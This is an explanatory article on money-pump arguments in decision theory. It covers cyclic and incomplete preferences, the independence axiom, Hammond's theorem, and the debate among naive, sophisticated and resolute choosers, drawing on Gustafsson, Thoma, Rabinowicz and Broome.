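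The Upfront pump can also take more than a small fee. Suppose the agent would still prefer each option in the cycle to the next if the preferred option cost one cent more, whatever the price of the other. The exploiter announces a series of offers in which the price falls by a cent each time: A for $1,000,000.02, B for $1,000,000.01, C for $1,000,000.00, A again for $999,999.99, and so on down to C for one cent. By the same reasoning, the agent takes the first offer and pays over a million dollars for something it already had.

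Arif Ahmed has defended cyclic preferences with a rule he calls self-regulation. An agent following this rule avoids, where it can, any choice that might lead to an outcome it wouldn't have picked from the full list of outcomes. Nobody in the candidate's position would pick A− from a list that included A, so a candidate who follows the rule declines the dean's first offer. Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction applies to this candidate too. If they decline, they will end up with B, and they prefer A− to B.

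### Offers that never end

Some philosophers argue that money pumps prove too much, because an infinite series of offers would exploit even someone who maximises expected utility. In Gustafsson's version, an exploiter keeps offering a person a little more money, forever. The person can stop after any offer and keep what they have received, but if they accept every offer, they must give all the money back and pay something extra. Accepting each offer seems better than stopping, since they could take the money and stop at the next one. But accepting every offer leaves them with A− when they could have kept A. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that a person who can't bind themselves to a plan or influence their own later choices is rationally required to accept every offer.

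Gustafsson again appeals to foresight. If rationality required the person to accept every offer, they could predict at the first offer that they would accept all the others. Accepting would then lead to A− and declining to A, so they should decline, which contradicts the assumption. To show that rationality doesn't even permit accepting every offer, he needs a more cautious kind of backward induction, in which it is irrational to choose an option if one of the results it could rationally lead to is worse than every result the alternative could rationally lead to.

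It is less clear what the person should do instead. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that they walk away with A at the start. They could plan to stop after a million offers, but the number is arbitrary, and on reaching it they would have no more reason to stop than before. He accepts that walking away means passing up free money. In his view, paying for what you could have kept is a sign of irrationality, but missing a sure gain need not be.

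That distinction is open to question, because ending with A when A+ was available is much the same kind of failure as ending with A− when A was available. Gustafsson defends it by arguing that giving an exploiter a free lunch is worrying in a way that merely doing worse than one could have is not. The Upfront pump against cycles is less vulnerable to this problem, since it uses only three offers. In a finite tree, an expected utility maximiser who uses backward induction always carries out one of the best plans available at the start, so the loss at the dean's desk does distinguish cyclic preferences from standard ones.

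### Is exploitability the fault, or a sign of it?

The argument doesn't depend on anyone meeting such a dean, so being exploited may be only a sign of what is wrong with cyclic preferences. The philosopher David Lewis made a similar point about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to someone whose probabilities are inconsistent. He argued that someone who would accept such bets is irrational, even if no bookmaker ever exploits them, because they hold two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction.

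Gustafsson took a similar view of money pumps in a 2013 article. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) summarises his view as being that openness to exploitation is "indicative, not constitutive" of what is wrong with Mr. S. Mr. S's preferences are supposed to guide his choices, but they can't, because if the dean offers him all three jobs at once, he will prefer another job to whichever one he picks. This is the original 1955 argument, and since it involves no trades, foresight doesn't help him.

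Levy objects that preferences between pairs of options don't settle what someone prefers when all three are available. In an example he takes from John Broome, Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then look cowardly. Offered all three, Maurice can happily choose Rome, which would seem cultured. One might reply that Maurice has no real cycle, because staying at home as a coward is a different outcome from simply staying at home. Levy answers that his objection holds even when the options don't differ in any way that matters. Someone who prefers C to A when only those two are available needn't prefer C to A when B is available too.

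If Levy is right about this, the case against cycles needs the series of trades. Adrian Piper also rejects Gustafsson's one-shot argument in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, holding that a money pump has to be spread over time. Levy thought the original pump failed too, because someone with a little forethought could avoid it. But he was writing six years before the Upfront pump, in which forethought leads the agent to pay. Backward induction also reduces each node of that pump to a comparison between two outcomes, so it needs only the agent's preferences between pairs.

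Rabinowicz, who devised the repeated-offers pump and helped devise the Upfront pump, doubts that being exploitable proves an agent irrational, partly because there can be good reasons for cyclic preferences. He describes a hundred options compared on a hundred criteria. The second option beats the first on 99 criteria, the third beats the second on 99, and so on up to the last option, which loses to the first on 99. Anyone who prefers whichever option wins on the overwhelming majority of criteria will have cyclic preferences.

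Rabinowicz also compares an agent over time to a married couple who jointly own a boat. The wife prefers a cabin to the boat, and the boat to a car, while the husband prefers the car to the cabin. The wife swaps the boat for the cabin, the husband swaps the cabin for the car, and the wife pays to swap the car for the boat. The couple have lost money, although neither has cyclic preferences and each made only trades they wanted. Rabinowicz thinks that a person's earlier and later selves can likewise lose out together without any one decision being irrational. In *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006), he concludes that money pumps support only conditional advice: people who want to get by without being unified over time had better avoid cyclic preferences.

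The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the husband and wife want different things, whereas the agent in a money pump has the same preferences throughout and knows at each node what it has already chosen. Gustafsson makes this point against a similar defence of cyclic preferences, and argues that such an agent should have no trouble coordinating with itself. If it still ends up paying, the obvious explanation is its preferences.

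### What the case against cycles assumes

Gustafsson's book sets out the premises that connect the Upfront pump to the conclusion that cyclic preferences are irrational:

- An agent should use backward induction at any node it can reach without an irrational choice.
- It is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free.
- If you prefer X to Y, there is some souring of X that you still prefer to Y.
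- Decision-tree separability holds.
- The series of offers is possible, however unlikely.
- If a set of preferences would force you to choose irrationally in some possible situation, it is irrational in every situation.

He includes the last premise to answer the complaint that corrupt deans are rare, since whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet. Those who share Rabinowicz's doubts can reject the second premise, at least for payments that result from a series of choices.

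The Upfront pump does not assume completeness. In its decision tree, the agent has to compare only C with A, B with C, and A− with B. It has a strict preference in each case, two of them from the cycle itself and the third from the premise about souring. It may have preferential gaps anywhere else, even between A− and C, which it had to compare in the standard pump. The Upfront pump is also forcing, meaning that the agent's preferences require it to go along with the exploiter at every step. The case against cycles therefore applies to agents with preferential gaps as well as those with complete preferences.

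Davidson and colleagues had been similarly careful about completeness. They asked whether it makes sense to say that the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*, and allowed that some things may be incomparable. Their comparability axiom therefore applied only within a set of options that the person could compare, and they did not try to show that someone with incomplete preferences is irrational. The Upfront pump doesn't show this either, because it forces a payment only when the agent has a strict preference at each node.

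## What do naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers do?

A candidate who planned to decline all the dean's offers in the Upfront pump and kept to the plan would leave with the full professorship and pay no fee. Economists have long asked whether people can rationally keep to such a plan, a question that first came up in connection with saving.

In 1955–6 the economist Robert Strotz published an article about people who plan their spending over time and later want to change the plan, even though nothing unexpected has happened. For example, someone may decide today to start saving next year, then prefer to put it off again when next year comes. People who don't foresee this keep making plans they won't carry out. Those who do can commit themselves in advance, perhaps by putting the money where they can't reach it, or settle for the best plan that they will actually follow.

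The economist Peter Hammond gave a sharper example in 1976. A potential addict would most like to try a drug and then stop, and would rather never try it than become addicted, but once they have tried it they will prefer to carry on. A naive chooser aims at the best plan without asking whether they will stick to it, so they try the drug and become addicted. A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction, predicts the addiction and never starts. A resolute chooser tries the drug and stops, because that was the plan. None of the three is myopic, unlike the candidate who considers each of the dean's offers as if it were the only one.

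The addict's preferences change along the way, but naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers can also choose differently from one another when their preferences stay the same.

### The gamble and the fee

Consider a gambler who prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. The gambler also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because they may well get nothing either way and the prize is bigger. Gustafsson adapts this case from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's variation on one of Allais's problems.

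Let A be $1 million for certain, B a one-in-two chance of $3 million, and C nothing. If p is 2/3, ApC is a two-in-three chance of $1 million, and BpC is a one-in-three chance of $3 million, since 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. So the gambler has A ≻ B and BpC ≻ ApC, which violates independence. No utility function fits both preferences. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires u($1M) > ½·u($3M). The second requires ⅓·u($3M) > ⅔·u($1M), or equivalently ½·u($3M) > u($1M).

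Gustafsson's Independence Money Pump, which he traces to Hammond and others, exploits these preferences. Suppose the gambler has a ticket for a draw. The organiser will pick 1, 2 or 3 at random and pay $3 million if the number is 2, so the ticket is worth BpC. If the number isn't 1, the organiser will say so and let the gambler swap the ticket for $1 million. Before the draw, the organiser offers, for $1,000, to remove the option to swap.

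```
[1]-- decline --( )-- 2 or 3 --[2]-- swap -- $1M
 |               |              |
pay              1             keep
 |               |              |
ticket         nothing        $3M if the number is 2,
minus $1,000                  nothing if it is 3
```

At node 1 the gambler can follow three plans. Their first choice is to decline to pay and keep the ticket (BpC). Their second choice is to pay the fee (B−pC−), which is only slightly worse, and their last choice is to decline to pay and then swap the ticket (ApC).

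The naive chooser aims for the best plan and declines to pay. If the number isn't 1, they face a choice between $1 million and a one-in-two chance of $3 million. They take the $1 million, and so have followed the plan they ranked last. The myopic chooser does the same, because the fee on its own is a loss.

The sophisticated chooser predicts that they would swap the ticket at node 2, so declining to pay would give them ApC. They prefer B−pC−, so they pay. The resolute chooser declines to pay and keeps the ticket, whatever they would otherwise prefer at node 2.

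| Number drawn | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $0 | −$1,000 | $0 |
| 2 | $1,000,000 | $2,999,000 | $3,000,000 |
| 3 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 | $0 |

The sophisticated chooser ends up $1,000 behind the resolute one whichever number comes up, so they have paid for what they could have kept for free. The naive chooser doesn't face a sure loss like this, because they do better than the resolute chooser if the number is 3, but they fail to carry out their own plan.

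The sophisticated chooser has paid to avoid information they could have acted on. Someone who maximises expected utility would never do this, since they can always ignore the information and turn down the offer. The decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray builds a similar case from the preferences of people who avoid bets with unknown probabilities. His *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) treats paying to avoid information as a standard symptom of combining such preferences with sophisticated choice.

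### Hammond's theorem

One reaction is that the shape of the tree shouldn't matter. The same prospects are available whether the gambler chooses before the draw or waits until node 2, so a rational gambler would end up with the same prospect either way. *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (Hammond 1988) bases an argument for expected utility theory on this idea, and *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond 1992) restates the argument for cases with known probabilities.

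Hammond considers a rule that lists the acceptable moves at every choice node of a decision tree. The rule may list several moves at a node, but it must always list at least one. He makes three assumptions about it:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every finite decision tree that anyone could construct from the possible consequences.
- Consistency: the rule lists the same moves at a node whether that node is part of a larger tree or the start of a tree of its own.
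- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same prospects available, the rule leads to the same acceptable prospects in both.

Consistency amounts to decision-tree separability. The terms vary, and some writers use "consequentialism" for separability itself.

The gambler can't satisfy all three assumptions. In a tree with no fee, the gambler learns whether the number is 1 and, if it isn't, chooses between A and B. By consistency they must choose there as they would if A and B were the whole problem, so they choose A, and the tree as a whole gives them ApC. In a second tree, they choose between ApC and BpC before the draw. The same two prospects are available, so by consequentialism they must choose ApC again, even though they prefer BpC.

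Hammond proves that a rule satisfying the three assumptions always selects the prospects ranked highest by a complete and transitive ordering that satisfies independence. Conversely, anyone who maximises such an ordering satisfies the assumptions. To derive expected utility, Hammond also needs a continuity assumption, which says roughly that a small change in the probabilities can't make an acceptable move unacceptable. Without it, an agent could rank prospects by their chance of the best outcome and use the chance of the second-best only to break ties. That agent satisfies the other assumptions, but no utility function represents its preferences.

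Naive and sophisticated choosers with the gambler's preferences give up consequentialism, because what they get depends on the shape of the decision tree. Resolute choosers give up consistency, because their choice at node 2 depends on a plan they made at node 1.

Hammond thinks that consistency is almost a tautology. An agent who has reached a node faces only what lies ahead, so an earlier recommendation has no force there. If the agent still cares about having made a resolution, then keeping or breaking it is a consequence and should be included in the decision tree. Critics such as Bernard Williams and Amartya Sen had pointed out that consequences can be widened in this way to include anything that might bear on a decision, and Hammond accepts that consequentialism has no definite implications until someone specifies what counts as a consequence.

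### Where the complete ordering comes from

The completeness of the ordering in Hammond's theorem comes almost entirely from the requirement that the rule list at least one acceptable move at every node. The theorem may therefore not be an argument against preferential gaps, even though it seems to prove completeness as well as independence.

If an agent must choose between only X and Y, the rule must accept X, Y or both. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, counts X as weakly preferred to Y whenever X is an acceptable choice from the two, so at least one is always weakly preferred to the other. If both are acceptable, the agent counts as indifferent. Hammond defends the requirement to accept at least one option by quoting the economist Kenneth Arrow, "Abstention from a decision cannot exist", and he includes abstaining as an option wherever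 it is possible. He also says his result excludes preferences on which consequences are incomparable, as Chang thinks they might be.

The person torn between law and the clarinet can easily meet this requirement, because they regard either career as an acceptable choice. A rule that always accepts at least one option is therefore compatible with preference gaps. Hammond's definition counts this person as indifferent, so it doesn't distinguish a gap from indifference.

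The ordering must also be transitive, so if two options rank equally, souring one makes it rank below the other. But when this person chooses from pairs, they accept either of A and B, and either of A− and B, yet only A from A and A−. So they must violate one of Hammond's other assumptions.

A small decision tree shows how consequentialism and consistency conflict. At the first node, the person can take A or move on to a second node, where they choose between A− and B. If they had all three options at once, they would accept A or B, but not A−, since they could have A instead. Consequentialism therefore requires that A− not be an acceptable result of the tree, and that moving on be acceptable, since it is the only way to get B. But consistency requires the person at the second node to treat A− and B as they would if offered only those two, and so to accept either.

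So Hammond's case against gaps depends on the same two assumptions as his case against the gambler. Someone who thinks the gambler may let an earlier plan affect a later choice can say the same about the person with the gap.

### The case for keeping to the plan

By the end of the 1980s several theorists were willing to give up separability. The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that people with preferences like the gambler's shouldn't be expected to forget the risks they have already run. When the organiser announces that the number isn't 1, the gambler has survived a one-in-three chance of getting nothing. In Machina's view that risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but can still affect what the gambler wants next. A gambler who takes it into account may prefer to keep the ticket at node 2, because the ticket is what remains of a gamble they wanted as a whole.

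Edward McClennen's book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) gives the fullest defence of resolute choice. Part of the appeal of resolute choice is that it turns the money pump argument against the people who use it. In the gambler's case, the sophisticated and the resolute chooser have the same preferences and face the same tree, but the resolute one finishes $1,000 ahead whatever happens. If the sophisticated chooser's loss reveals a fault, it seems to lie in sophisticated choice rather than in their shared preferences.

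McClennen describes a resolute person as having reached "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". On this picture, the sophisticated chooser treats their later self as a stranger whose behaviour they can predict but not influence. Jaffray points out that game theorists would regard sophisticated choice as the natural solution to a non-cooperative game. He asks why the later self should cooperate, since the gambler at node 2 has nothing further to gain from the earlier self's plan. He answers that the selves of one person share many interests and can't hide their intentions from one another, which should make cooperation easier than it is among strangers.

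Jaffray also examines how much the selves need to cooperate. The least they could promise is never to make a move that belongs only to dominated plans, meaning plans that do worse than some other plan whatever happens. This promise stops the organiser from collecting the fee, because every plan that includes paying it is dominated. But the gambler would still swap the ticket at node 2, because swapping is part of an undominated plan, and would get the same result as the naive chooser. Jaffray constructs a more complicated example in which each self keeps this promise and their choices still add up to a dominated plan. To rule that out, the later selves have to take some account of what the earlier ones intended for the whole tree.

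### Five ways to be resolute

McClennen's comparison shows that the gambler would do better by being resolute, but it doesn't explain what is going on in the gambler's mind when they turn down $1 million that they would ordinarily take. Gustafsson finds six explanations in the literature and argues that none of them defeats money-pump arguments. The least ambitious, the Conservative Approach, requires people to keep to a plan only as long as they don't prefer to leave it, so it can't help the gambler, who does prefer to leave.

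The simplest account of resolute choice is that the gambler still prefers the $1 million and turns it down anyway. The philosophers David Gauthier and Lara Buchak have both written about resolution in these terms. Gustafsson objects that the outcomes in a decision tree are meant to include everything the agent cares about, so the gambler's preference already takes everything into account and nothing is left to justify acting against it. A defender might say that people who follow the plan do better than people who never adopt it and so pay the fee. Gustafsson replies that this was a reason to adopt the plan at node 1, but that by node 2 the fee no longer matters and the gambler is choosing between $1 million and an even chance of $3 million. The best answer to him is that preferences between gambles don't have this much authority, a view Johanna Thoma develops in *Instrumental Rationality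 Without Separability* (2018).

McClennen suggested that adopting a plan can change what a person prefers. The gambler who has resolved to keep the ticket would then prefer it at node 2 and wouldn't be tempted to swap it. Gustafsson answers that having to change one's preferences to escape exploitation is evidence against the original preferences. That seems too quick in the gambler's case, because the change may apply to little beyond this choice. If someone offered them $1 million or a fresh coin toss for $3 million the next day, they would still take the $1 million, so they haven't come to accept independence.

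Gustafsson has another objection to this account that is harder to answer. If the gambler can decline to pay either with or without adopting a plan that changes their preferences, these are two different options, and the tree should include both. An exploiter could then charge so much for the option that changes the gambler's preferences that they wouldn't choose it, which would leave them with the original problem. Such a charge would be strange, but the objection only requires it to be possible.

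A third account, which goes back to Strotz and to Hammond's article of 1976, is that people who adopt a plan can no longer depart from it. Gustafsson thinks this describes planning poorly, since someone who has decided to refuse an offer can still accept it. He also points out that the tree includes a node where the gambler can swap the ticket. A gambler who could remove that node would have an extra option, just as Odysseus could sail past the Sirens either tied to the mast or free. People can sometimes bind themselves, and a sophisticated chooser who could do so for free would get the same result as a resolute one. But this doesn't help a gambler who can only bind themselves by paying the organiser.

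McClennen later proposed that resolute people have a preference about their preferences. The gambler would still prefer $1 million to the ticket, but would also have a higher-order preference for being steadfast, and would act on that one. Gustafsson objects that a preference strong enough to determine the choice belongs in the gambler's overall preferences, which the axioms are about. This objection seems right, and the natural response is to accept it and redescribe the outcomes at node 2 as "the ticket, having kept to my plan" and "$1 million, having abandoned my plan".

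Machina and, in later work, McClennen took this last approach. If outcomes include how the agent arrived at them, the gambler can prefer the ticket at node 2 without violating or changing any preference. The pump may also be impossible, since an outcome that includes a history can appear only in trees that contain that history.

Machina supports the approach with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about who gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick a child herself. The coin favours Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat, although the children differ only in the result of a toss that is already over. Her preference seems perfectly rational, and it depends on a part of the decision tree that she can no longer reach.

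Gustafsson agrees that the mother is rational but denies that she cares about the past for its own sake. He thinks she cares about fairness, and that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. But he thinks it is irrational to care for its own sake about whether one has kept to a plan or fallen for a money pump. Once an agent can no longer have A for free, the lost opportunity is a sunk cost. Having adopted a plan does not in itself give an agent a reason to follow it, and in the Upfront pump the candidate who plans to keep A prefers C to A even when making the plan.

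This last point doesn't apply to the gambler. When they make their plan, they want to keep the ticket at node 2 because they prefer BpC to ApC. So they can say that they keep it to get the gamble they wanted all along and still rank first among the original three, not to honour the plan for its own sake. Machina's defenders can also ask why a risk someone has already faced can't matter to that person in the way that fairness matters to the mother. Gustafsson needs a substantive view about what it is rational to care about, and he admits that this departs from a purely formal decision theory. Money-pump arguments were attractive partly because they seemed to need no such view.

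Redescribing outcomes can go too far. If any feature of a gamble can become part of its outcomes, almost any pattern of choice will fit expected utility theory. The gambler would then be rational, but they would no longer be a counterexample to independence, and independence would rule out very little.

### Thoma's defence of choosing against preference

Thoma defends the gambler without redescribing outcomes. She takes instrumental rationality to be choosing the best means to one's ends, and asks which of a person's attitudes determine those ends. Her example uses Allais's lotteries, but the argument applies in the same way to the gambler.

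On one view, a person's preferences among the prospects still open to them determine their ends at each moment. The gambler at node 2 is then right to take the $1 million, because the plan they abandon served ends they no longer have. On another view, their preferences among the prospects open at the start fix their ends throughout. They are then right to keep the ticket, and there is no reason to be a sophisticated chooser. Hammond's argument requires the gambler both to act on their current preference at every node and to end up with what they preferred at the outset. Thoma argues that each requirement is plausible only on the view of ends that undermines the other requirement.

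She then argues that defenders of expected utility theory shouldn't want preferences between gambles to count as ends. If such preferences were ends, someone might want certainty so much that they prefer a guaranteed bad outcome to a gamble whose every possible result is better. This preference wouldn't be instrumentally irrational, because instrumental rationality takes a person's ends as given. Even the modest principle that one shouldn't choose an option that is worse in every case would have no justification. To defend that principle, one has to say that only outcomes are ends and that gambles are means to them.

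But if gambles are only means, a person's ends usually don't settle which gamble to choose. Thoma imagines the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies, deciding whether to give up 40 of them for a 50% chance of 100. It seems he could rationally choose either way. She thinks instrumental rationality should therefore permit a wide range of attitudes to risk, apart from extreme ones, unless someone gives a positive argument for a narrower range.

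On this view, paying the organiser is a mistake judged by outcomes alone, because the gambler ends up with $1,000 less than they could have had, whichever number comes up. But they can avoid this loss without adopting preferences that satisfy independence. They can decline to pay and keep the ticket, against their preference at node 2. Or they can decline to pay, foreseeing that they will take the $1 million, against their preference at node 1. Either way they act against a preference between gambles, which on this view isn't one of their ends. The naive chooser's result is therefore acceptable too, even though they reach it by failing to predict their own behaviour.

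Teddy Seidenfeld had instead argued that people like the gambler commit no error by paying, because keeping the ticket without paying isn't really an option for someone who knows they would swap it. Thoma replies that it isn't an option only because such people insist on sophisticated choice, which itself needs a defence. The only defence she finds depends on treating preferences between gambles as ends.

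Her argument weakens the case for independence more than the case against cyclic preferences. The candidate with the three job offers has preferences among riskless outcomes, so turning down a preferred job means acting against attitudes that count as ends on her view. She concedes that this looks irrational in cases of temptation, where someone's preferences among outcomes change temporarily. Gustafsson could also reject her starting point. If preferences between gambles reflect everything a person cares about, including how much risk they are willing to take, it is unclear why the person should be free to ignore them.

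Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, goes further and argues that even someone with cyclic preferences could escape exploitation by judging a series of choices as a whole. Under a rule she takes from tournament theory, a person may not choose an option if another available option is preferred both to it and to everything it is preferred to. In the original version of the dean's offers, this rules out the full professorship minus a fee (A−), because the candidate prefers A to A− and also to B, the only job they like less than A−. The other three results pass, so the candidate may end up with any of the jobs but may not pay to end up with the one they started with.

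Gustafsson considers the same rule applied at each node to the options that remain. When the dean makes his last offer, A is no longer available, so the rule no longer excludes A− and the naive candidate pays. Thoma applies the rule to all the options that were available over the whole series, so the candidate must turn down a trade that they want. She points out that even in a single choice among A, B and C, the rule requires the candidate to take one job although they prefer another.

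In the same article, Thoma gives a reason to defer less to preferences in general. People usually work out what they prefer only at the end of deliberation, by weighing what they like and dislike about each option, and they can make mistakes in doing so. The resulting preference can misrepresent what they care about, and acting against it may serve them better. This explains why it can be rational to override a mistaken preference, but the gambler may have made no mistake. To justify keeping the ticket in that case, Thoma needs the further claim that rationality sets standards for a whole series of choices. Many decision theorists deny this and hold that requirements of rationality apply only to a person at a single time. On their view, what the gambler should do at node 2 depends on the gambler's preferences at that moment, however good the earlier plan was.

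## Can an agent with incomplete preferences be money-pumped?

Someone torn between law and the clarinet can end up worse off without ever accepting an offer they like less than what they have. Suppose they start with the law career (A) and know they can swap it for the clarinet career (B), and then swap that for the law career with the longer commute (A−).

```
[1]--- swap ---[2]--- swap --- A−
 |              |
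keep           keep
 |              |
 A              B
```

On the two rankings used earlier, the swaps change the person's scores like this:

| Step | First ranking | Second ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start with A | 10 | 0 |
| Swap A for B | −10 | +10 |
| Swap B for A− | +9 | −11 |
| End with A− | 9 | −1 |

Each swap moves the person up on one ranking and down on the other, so they have no preference for or against it. But the two swaps together leave them a point lower on each ranking, and they could have kept A by refusing the first offer.

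The same offers wouldn't work on someone indifferent between A and B, who would prefer B to A− and so refuse the second swap.

Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump. He traces it to a 1997 essay by Ruth Chang and credits Broome (1999, 2000) with the general principle that making both swaps is irrational.

An agent can suffer this loss without an exploiter. Broome's *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* gives the example of a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France, who could stay with his mother or try to join the Free French forces in Britain. One day the student can travel by a fairly safe route, and he decides to stay. By the next day only a more dangerous route is left, and he decides to go. He ends up on the dangerous route when he could have taken the safer one. If he had faced all three options at once, taking the dangerous route would have been plainly wrong.

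### Why the exploiter can't count on a profit

A forcing pump, such as the Upfront pump against cyclic preferences, leaves the agent no rational way to refuse at any step. In a non-forcing pump, going along is never irrational, but the agent could rationally refuse at some step. Gustafsson credits the distinction to a 2010 article he wrote with Nicolas Espinoza.

The pump against gaps is non-forcing because the person has no preference between B and A− at node 2 and may keep the clarinet. If they do, they have lost nothing, and the exploiter has given up B for A, which might not be a trade the exploiter wanted. Gustafsson therefore thinks non-forcing pumps are an implausible way to make money.

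Looking ahead doesn't guarantee that the person avoids the loss, though. A naive chooser would rule out the plan that leads to A−, since A is available, but might set out to get B. At node 2, A is no longer available, and their preferences don't rule out taking A−. A sophisticated chooser needs to predict their own choice at node 2, but their preferences don't determine it. If they expect to keep B, they have no preference between swapping and keeping A. If they expect to take A−, they should refuse the first offer. Gustafsson says it is unclear what they should do if they can't rule out either choice.

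In another version, which Gustafsson credits to Hammond, the person is at risk whichever option they choose first. They choose between A and B. If they choose A, they can then swap it for B−, a soured version of B, and if they choose B, they can swap it for A−. They can always keep what they first chose instead.

How much an agent with gaps would lose depends on how it settles choices that its preferences leave open. In the original pump, someone who tosses a coin each time has a one-in-four chance of ending with A−. Suppose the exploiter carries on, offering B− for A−, then a twice-soured A for B−, and so on, and repeats any offer that the person declines. After twenty offers, the coin-tosser will have accepted about ten, and their career will have been soured about five times. Someone who follows Bewley's rule of inertia, and swaps only for something they prefer, would never give up A.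 If their preferences are transitive, a chain of such swaps can't leave them with something worse than they started with.

### Parity, clumps and offers that come as a surprise

The journal *Utilitas* published an exchange about whether this kind of pump works against Chang's idea of parity and Hsieh's idea of clumps.

Martin Peterson (2007), in *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice*, argued that either view leaves people open to exploitation. His central premise is that value guides choice. We may not choose a less valuable option over a more valuable one, but we may choose either of two options that are equally valuable, on a par or in the same clump. If law and the clarinet are on a par, and so are the clarinet and the soured law career, the person may therefore swap law for the clarinet and then the clarinet for the soured law career.

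Gustafsson objects that Peterson's agent reasons myopically. Swapping law for the clarinet may be fine when that is the only decision to make, but it doesn't follow that the swap is still fine when the person knows it will make A− available. Gustafsson also doubts that a gap between two options makes either one permitted. He says only that neither choice is irrational, although this distinction doesn't affect the pump.

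Clumps are harder to exploit than parity. If clumps don't overlap and B shares a clump with both A and A−, then A and A− are also in the same clump, so a person who ends with A− instead of A has lost nothing by the standard that sorts options into clumps. Peterson assumed that clumps don't overlap because otherwise a pump would be trivial to construct. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen (2012), in *Clumps and Pumps*, replied that Peterson had failed to show that clumps allow exploitation.

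In Steglich-Petersen's presentation of the pump, the offers come as a surprise, because it might be irrational for a person to begin a series of choices that they know will leave them worse off. This avoids Gustafsson's objection about foresight, but it weakens the argument in another way, because a loss that the person couldn't foresee doesn't count against their preferences.

### Was it a mistake to give up law?

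Suppose the person knows about both offers, makes both swaps and ends with A−. Cyclic preferences were to blame for the earlier money pump because they required every swap. Incomplete preferences permit each swap without requiring it, so this person may have chosen badly even though there is nothing wrong with their preferences. Philosophers disagree about which choice, if any, was the mistake.

Gustafsson argues that the mistake was giving up law, because the person has reason to regret that decision. They prefer law to A−, which they ended up with. They don't prefer the clarinet to A−, so they have no such reason to regret giving up the clarinet.

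On this view, giving up law is irrational even if the person later keeps the clarinet. In 2016 Gustafsson held that giving up law is a mistake only if the person later takes A−. He abandoned that position because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on what happens afterwards. He still allows the rationality of a choice to depend on what the person predicts they will do.

This has an odd consequence for a lawyer who is certain that they would turn down A−. They could rationally take the clarinet if it were the only offer, but Gustafsson says they must stay in law because there will be a second offer, even though they are sure to refuse it. He accepts this, since his argument makes no assumption about what the person expects to do. He also points out that giving up law could leave them with A−, which is worse than A, and could not get them anything they prefer to A, since they prefer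 neither B nor A− to it.

This advice protects the person from the simple pump, but the same caution is what Gustafsson uses to build a forcing pump against them.

Hammond's version poses a bigger problem for this answer. If ending with A− shows that starting with B was a mistake, then ending with B− should show that starting with A was a mistake. The person would then have no rational first choice. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to reject part of Gustafsson's reasoning or conclude that the preferences are irrational.

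### Was it a mistake to give up the clarinet?

Most people would probably advise the person to pick either career and stick with it, which implies that the last swap is the mistake. One argument for this uses forward induction, which here means deliberating on the assumption that your past choices were rational. Giving up law made sense only if the person was going to keep the clarinet, so they should now keep it.

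Gustafsson replies that law is no longer available at node 2, so the fact that the person once had it is a sunk cost. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* makes the same objection with a half-built canal. Having paid for the first half gives Hillary no more reason to finish the canal than she would have if that half had formed naturally. Likewise, suppose two people can each swap a cup of coffee for a cup of tea. One was given the coffee, and the other chose it over a slightly better tea. They face the same choice now, so it is hard to see why only the second must keep the coffee.

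The comparison with sunk costs is imperfect. Someone influenced by past spending usually chooses a worse option, whereas neither B nor A− is worse than the other, so considering the past would only settle a choice that the person's preferences leave open. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* concedes that people may settle such choices by considering what they turned down, but denies that rationality can require them to. A rule that required it would stop the money pump, but would need its own defence.

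Broome considers whether something other than the refused option could make the last choice wrong. When the student decides to stay with his mother, he forms an intention, and Broome thinks it is irrational to drop an intention without reconsidering it. But the student can reconsider and change his mind, so this makes leaving irrational only if he hasn't done so. Chang's idea that people can create reasons by committing themselves might work better. If the student commits himself to his mother, staying becomes more valuable to him, perhaps valuable enough to make leaving wrong the next day. But Chang accepts that people sometimes drift into a choice without committing themselves.

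The philosopher Luke Elson offers a more formal argument. The student ought not to both turn down the safer route and then take the dangerous one. Once he has turned down the safer route, that can't be changed, so he ought not to take the dangerous one. Broome answers with a case in which both routes are clearly better than staying. The student wrongly stays on the first day, and on the second only the dangerous route is left. He should obviously take it, even though he will then have done both. So the rule against doing both no longer holds once he has made the first choice.

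### Two acceptable choices that go badly together

Alternatively, the person may have gone wrong overall, but not in either choice. Gustafsson discusses an example of this from Rabinowicz's *Value Relations Revisited* (2012). The agent is undecided between two complete rankings, which order A, A− and B as the career rankings do. Swapping A for B is acceptable because one ranking favours it, and swapping B for A− is acceptable because the other does. But the two swaps together are not acceptable, because both rankings put A above A−.

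As stated, the example assumes that the agent considers each offer in isolation. Rabinowicz suggested to Gustafsson that the agent might instead be wrongly confident that they would keep B. Gustafsson still objects that a verdict on the whole sequence can't guide anyone, because people make choices one at a time. If the verdict implies that the agent shouldn't take A− at node 2, then taking A− is a mistake in its own right. If it doesn't, it never affects what the agent should do. He therefore holds that if a series of choices is irrational, at least one of the choices, or the preferences and beliefs behind them, must be irrational too.

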